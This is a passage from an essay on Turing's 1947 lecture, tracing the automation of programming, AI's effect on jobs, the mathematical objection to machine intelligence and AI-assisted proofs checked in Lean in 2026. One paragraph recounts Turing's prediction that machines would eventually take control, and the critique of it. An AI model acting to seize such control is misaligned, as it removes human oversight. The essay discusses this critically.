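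As for the first premise, organisations often make work stereotyped on purpose. Jon Agar argues this about the British civil service in *The Government Machine*, a history of the computer reviewed by Brown (2013) in *Machinations*. From 1854 the service had an elite of generalists who instructed a larger staff of "mechanical" clerks. Agar thinks this division of labour prepared the ground for the computer long before anybody built one. If he is right, a job that looks too varied to automate may stop looking that way once somebody has divided it up.

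Turing said only that masters were "liable to get replaced". His argument is about techniques, and it does not show that the masters will run out of work, because a master whose old technique is now done by a machine may have found a deeper one.

### "Well chosen gibberish"

Turing also thought that the masters might refuse to give up their jobs. They would then make their work seem mysterious and answer any dangerous suggestion with excuses in "well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction "a very real danger".

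Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, complains that historians have often treated Turing's irony as a joke, and quotes Hodges's biography, in which English humour mutes the radical in Turing. But Hodges also read "gibberish" as a serious, if less than tactful, answer to Sir Charles Darwin of the NPL, who had written to the Times in November 1946 that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Gonçalves goes further and reads the passage as political satire aimed at intellectuals who protect their power. He cites Agar, who thought Turing had turned the computer into a threat to the generalists at the top of the civil service.

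The text of the lecture supports a narrower target. Turing defined the masters as the people who write instruction tables, and in February 1947 the ACE's masters were Turing and a few colleagues. Neither Darwin nor the heads of government departments were among them. Gonçalves also supposes that the "dangerous suggestions" would come from the machines, but the phrase more naturally refers to somebody suggesting that a master's job be automated. Turing was probably both joking about his own profession and giving a serious warning.

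Turing's wider attack on intellectuals is easier to find in his later work. In 1948 he listed an unwillingness to accept rivals in intellectual power among the objections to intelligent machinery, and remarked that intellectual people "have more to lose". In 1950 he suggested that they were especially prone to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope machines cannot think.

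In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their work. He now thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. But he expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

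Copeland calls this ending "comic-strip stuff", though he adds that it shows how well Turing understood the potential of the universal machine. The "therefore" is weak because a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still have no wish to run anything, and Turing did not say how it would get the power to do so. He was more cautious in a BBC broadcast in May 1951. He imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that if machines ever surpassed us, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

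Turing's warning about gibberish is hard to apply. An expert who says that her work cannot be reduced to rules may be protecting her job or honestly describing tacit skill, and the two can sound exactly alike. The only good test is to try to automate the work, as happened with programming.

### Automatic programming

Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow, wrote to Turing in 1951 with an idea for a program that would write other programs in the machine's own code. Strachey himself called the idea "utopian" (Hodges, 2016). Within about a year Alick Glennie had written a simple system of this kind for the Manchester computer, and Grace Hopper had written another in the United States. The breakthrough was Fortran, which John Backus's team at IBM released in 1957. A scientist could write something close to an ordinary formula, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine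 instructions and assigned everything a place in memory. Fortran programs needed roughly a twentieth as many statements as the hand-written code they replaced.

Backus later described the resistance in terms very close to Turing's. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, he recalled that many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed tools that relieved them of clerical work but met more ambitious plans with hostility and derision.

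Some of their doubts were reasonable. Earlier automatic systems had made programs run several times more slowly, when an hour on a large computer was very expensive. So Backus's team put most of its effort into making the compiled code fast. Resistance then collapsed, and an April 1958 survey of 26 IBM 704 sites found that more than half were using Fortran for most of their problems. The programmers, Turing's "masters", had also automated their own work, which he had feared they would refuse to do.

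Programming jobs still multiplied. The United States had at most a few thousand programmers in the mid-1950s and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2023. When a tool cuts the labour in each program to a twentieth, employment still rises if demand for programs grows more than twentyfold, and it grew far more than that.

The Bureau also counts "computer programmers" separately, who mainly turn other people's designs into code. Their number fell from about 530,000 in 2000 to under 150,000 in 2023. Some of the fall comes from employers changing job titles, but as Turing's argument would suggest, the more stereotyped job shrank while the number of people who decided what to build grew.

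New work has kept appearing across the economy, though it may not always keep pace with automation. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor and colleagues (2024) compared census lists of job titles and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. They also found that automation had reduced demand for labour faster since 1980 than in the four decades before.

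### Tasks and jobs since 2022

AI now does much of what the masters did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about work in which somebody has to decide what is worth building. Models also fail half the tasks of that length, so people still have plenty to check.

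The share of code that AI writes has risen just as fast. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. These figures measure how much of the work is automated, which can reveal little about jobs. Compilers, such as those for Fortran, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and people still work as programmers.

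The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data on millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers in this age group fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

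Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in books more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If so, AI can now replace junior programmers more easily than senior ones, who have more of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Another 2025 study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, used the career histories of some 62 million workers and found that firms that adopted AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people, with few extra dismissals.

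Critics object that the decline among young developers began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI could do very little of a programmer's job. Interest rates were rising sharply in the same months, and technology companies were ending a hiring boom that had begun in the pandemic. Allowing for firm-wide shocks does not fully answer this objection, because a firm that needs to save money may well stop hiring beginners first. At the Yale Budget Lab, Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, but a study on that scale could easily miss a change confined to young people in a few occupations. The payroll evidence makes it likely that beginners have lost opportunities, but it is uncertain how much of the loss is due to AI.

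*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. These figures are evidence only of what students expect, because widespread fear of AI would reduce enrolment whether or not the fear was justified.

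### Limbs and sense organs

Turing discussed the servants first, but he did not say that they would be replaced first. The punched-card operators did disappear long before the programmers, because magnetic tapes and disks replaced the cards and users began typing in their own data. Robots had little to do with it. Repairing the machines proved much harder to automate, and technicians still replace faulty parts in data centres by hand.

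Robots are only now beginning to do comparable work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. Somebody still has to stand by for the failures, and the company presented the trial as a proof of concept. By then, AI was already writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Among the jobs that remain, machines are therefore taking over the masters' work of writing instructions faster than the servants' manual work.

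One reason is that programmers have left a vast written record of their work for machines to learn from, and a computer can test a program in seconds. Nobody has a comparable record of how hands pick up car parts, and a robot's mistakes take time and break things. The robot's shape would probably have surprised Turing. In his May 1951 broadcast, as Gonçalves quotes it, he hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human form, and expected the results to have "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". He was thinking of attempts to make machines seem human, whereas manufacturers want human-shaped robots because they built their factories for workers with two arms and two legs.

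## Mathematics by machine and the argument that intelligence requires mistakes

Turing closed the lecture by saying that some people might see a contradiction in the idea of an intelligent machine. In the mild version of this objection, "acting like a machine" means being unable to adapt. Turing answered that earlier machines had too little storage to be given any discretion. The "more aggressive" version, which he later called the mathematical objection, starts from his own best-known theorem, which implies that for certain logical systems no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. Any machine built to do so must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician given the same formula can look for new methods of proof, and so ought to reach a decision eventually.

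### What Turing proved in 1936

The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic, now called first-order logic, is provable. Turing heard of the problem in 1935 in Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. He took "method" to mean anything one of his machines could carry out, and proved that no machine can do what Hilbert asked.

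Every machine has a finite table of behaviour, so all possible machines can go into one numbered list. If some machine could pick out the ones that print digits for ever, an engineer could use the shortened list to build a new machine. Its first digit would differ from the first digit of the first machine on the shortened list, its second digit from the second digit of the second machine, and so on. The new machine would also print digits for ever, so it would have to be on the shortened list itself, say in fiftieth place. Its fiftieth digit would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible. Therefore, no machine can pick out the ones that print for ever.

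Turing used this to show that no machine can always determine whether another will ever print a 0. He then wrote, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine does print a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also determine whether any machine ever prints a 0, so no such method exists. Alonzo Church at Princeton had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier in a different way.

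The theorem is about a single machine that has to deal with every formula. For any one formula, some machine prints the correct one-word answer. The difficulty is also one-sided, because the provable formulae are "computably enumerable but not computable" (Cooper, 2012, *The Incomputable Alan Turing*). A machine can go through all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually reach a proof if the formula has one. If there is no proof, the machine searches for ever, and no general rule exists for deciding when to stop it.

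### A machine that may be wrong

Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". It could occasionally give a wrong answer instead of sometimes giving none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues let them try again. He concluded that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". His own 1936 paper had needed a published correction. Cooper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered him as fond of asking, "What's a factor of two between friends?" and as methodical "only by fits and starts".

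In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently worked out what a machine would gain from being allowed to make mistakes, which Turing had not done. In their trial-and-error procedure, the machine immediately answers "unprovable" and then searches for a proof. If it finds one, it changes its answer to "provable". The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because however long the search has run without finding a proof, a user cannot tell whether "unprovable" is the final answer.

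Turing's proof began with the question of whether a given machine prints digits for ever. No procedure is guaranteed to settle on the right answer to this question, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times.

Turing's conclusion also goes further than his theorem, which rules out only a machine that always answers and is always right. A machine that sometimes gives no answer can avoid error. Turing mentioned this possibility but did not pursue it, presumably because the objection was that machines would sometimes fail to answer. His reply removes an obstacle to intelligent machines but gives no reason to expect them, since making mistakes is not enough for intelligence. A machine that tosses a coin to judge each formula makes many mistakes and shows no intelligence.

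### The objection revived

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas revived the objection in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose defended a version of it in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". The sentence is true, but the system cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose apply this result to any machine claimed to be the equal of a human mathematician. They argue that the machine's theorems form such a system, so there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that the mathematician can see to be true. They conclude that the mathematician is not equivalent to the machine.

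Penrose and Lucas did not think Turing's argument could be defended by appealing to human mistakes. Penrose argued that mathematicians can correct their slips, leaving a consistent body of unassailable results. Lucas pointed out that an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas mathematicians who contradict themselves do not then believe everything.

Putnam had already given the best answer in 1960. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to match a human being. Penrose's appeal to correction does not help, because mathematicians cannot determine whether they have found their last error, just as the trial-and-error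 machine cannot determine whether its answer "unprovable" is final.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects to the idealisation itself, arguing that Gödel's theorem applies to people only if they are infallible and reason solely by formal rules, and that psychological experiments contradict both assumptions. Near-infallibility is not enough, because a formal system with a single contradiction can prove everything. Penrose could reply that he is describing what mathematicians can know in principle, but then he would need some evidence that this ideal is consistent. Turing's short answer in 1950 was that his opponents had asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, still finds this answer satisfying.

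The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks Turing conceded more to the objection than this suggests. In *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (2003), he argues that Turing believed mathematicians can keep inventing methods of proof, so no fixed set of rules generates everything they could prove. On this reading, Turing's answer was that a machine could learn new methods too, and that mistakes are part of learning. This fits the lecture, where the objection comes straight after the learning machine, but it leaves Turing's answer incomplete. A machine that learns by a fixed rule, with no contact with the outside world, is still running one program, and another machine could list everything it will ever prove. Talking to people would let it prove more than that only if they could tell it things that no machine could have produced.

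A more recent theorem supports a careful version of Turing's conclusion. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Alexander Bastounis and colleagues call an AI consistent if it gives the same answer to a problem however the problem is worded. They prove that there are problems, some of them in basic arithmetic, on which any consistent AI that always answers will be wrong infinitely often. The paradox is that another AI can get the same problems right if each comes in only one wording. Wording matters because anyone can see that 0 is zero, but showing that "the number of counterexamples to this conjecture" is zero may require proving the conjecture. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy AI must be able to say "I don't know", an option Turing passed over.

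### Fair play

Turing extended his plea for fair play to education. He argued that a human mathematician has had long training and constant contact with other people, so it would be unfair to test a machine that has had neither. He also asked people not to expect too much of a machine, since "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge".

Estrada reads the plea as a complaint about double standards, in which people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same performance. He allows that some differences may be justified, such as stricter safety rules for driverless cars than for human drivers. Mathematics offers another example, because a referee who finds a mistake in a colleague's paper has some idea of how people go wrong and whether the rest of the paper is likely to be correct, but knows much less about the errors a new kind of machine makes.

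By 2026 machines had been trained as Turing wanted, on an enormous quantity of human writing, and mathematicians were the ones asking for equal treatment. In August, during a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed academic norms, the company told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The mathematician Fournier-Facio replied that OpenAI should be "held to the same academic standards that we are" (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Scientific American, 2026).

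### Exact languages

Earlier in the lecture, Turing had warned that the machine would take everything literally, "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so its users would have to say exactly what they meant. They could use any exact language, as long as somebody had written instruction tables to interpret it. He therefore expected symbolic logic to become much more useful in practice.

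Turing was right: compilers and interpreters are the instruction tables he described, and some programming languages are based directly on logic. John McCarthy took the notation for functions in Lisp (1958) from Church's work of the 1930s, and a program in Prolog (1972) is a list of logical statements from which the computer derives answers. Language models now also accept instructions in ordinary, inexact English. Turing did not anticipate this in the lecture, although he had told the Daily Telegraph something similar a few months earlier.

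He also expected attempts to make machines manipulate formulae. In 1953 two American students wrote programs that could differentiate formulae, and in 1961 James Slagle's SAINT solved 84 of its 86 test problems in integration. Such programs are now everyday tools for students and engineers. Turing thought programs of this kind would need a logical system close to normal mathematical practice but as unambiguous as possible. Most computer algebra developed without one, and some programs made mistakes as a result, such as simplifying √(x²) to x, which is false when x is negative.

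Proof checkers fit his description much better. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. People write definitions, programs and proofs in a single language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean*. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which assigns each mathematical object to a type and so rules out many meaningless expressions. Turing published a paper on practical forms of type theory in 1948.

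Lean is as literal as Turing warned. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line version in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempt to prove them.

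### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error had ruined an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. A sign error is the kind of blunder Turing wanted people to forgive. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of the true error rate, because finding mistakes in a paper requires close reading.

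About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, though none of the three withdrawn papers did. But Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code did more.

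The most famous result of the year was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero control how the prime numbers are spread. He conjectured that all these zeros, apart from some that are easy to locate, lie on the line of numbers with real part ½. If so, the usual estimate of the number of primes below a given size is always close. For primes below a trillion, of which there are about 37.6 billion, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

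In 1950 Turing ran the Manchester computer overnight to try to refute the Riemann hypothesis by finding a zero of the zeta function off the critical line. He found that the first 1,104 zeros were all on it. A search like this could never prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed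 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Volunteers checked the code within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code, which ran without errors and gave them all the same raw proof.
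3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

For two of these checkers there is also a mathematical guarantee, "relative to set theory", that no wrong proof will get past them. The qualification is needed because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the guarantee has to rest on some further assumption.

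On the day Alpöge released the proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, several people using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

### The finder and the checker

Checking a finished formal proof is mechanical, because the proof has finitely many steps and fixed rules determine whether each one is allowed. Finding a proof is a search in which a program can guess, follow analogies and be wrong thousands of times. If every attempt has to pass the checker, a wrong guess wastes time but does not become a false theorem. The combined system can therefore make the mistakes Turing associated with intelligence and still output only correct results. It doesn't answer every question,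 which is consistent with the 1936 theorem.

People must still judge what the checker cannot, above all whether the formal statement means what they intended. Experts had already settled this for the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements are much harder to check. In a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the code proved it.

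A formal proof may also fail to match the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis and two colleagues show such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof can still be correct, but it does not establish that the written argument is. The kernel may also contain a bug, as Lean's once did, which is why the volunteers in November used so many separate checkers.

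### Where human interest is going

As machines did more of the mathematics, Turing expected human interest to move towards "philosophical questions of what can in principle be done". This happened to some extent, as the theory of computation became a large subject covering both what machines can do and how much time and memory they need. But its questions are mathematical, so machines can work on them too. OpenAI's October manuscripts, for example, included results in computer science.

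Mathematicians' statements in late 2026 were mostly about understanding. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected Alpöge's proof to stand but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that extracting the ideas would take years. Terence Tao ranked that week's AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues had supported a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but warned that rushing it would probably cause lasting damage. A group of professional mathematicians opposed to AI in the subject called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding, and Tao reposted its statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

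Finding proofs is no longer a human speciality, and explaining them may not remain one either, since AI can help with both. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, they have to do the understanding themselves.
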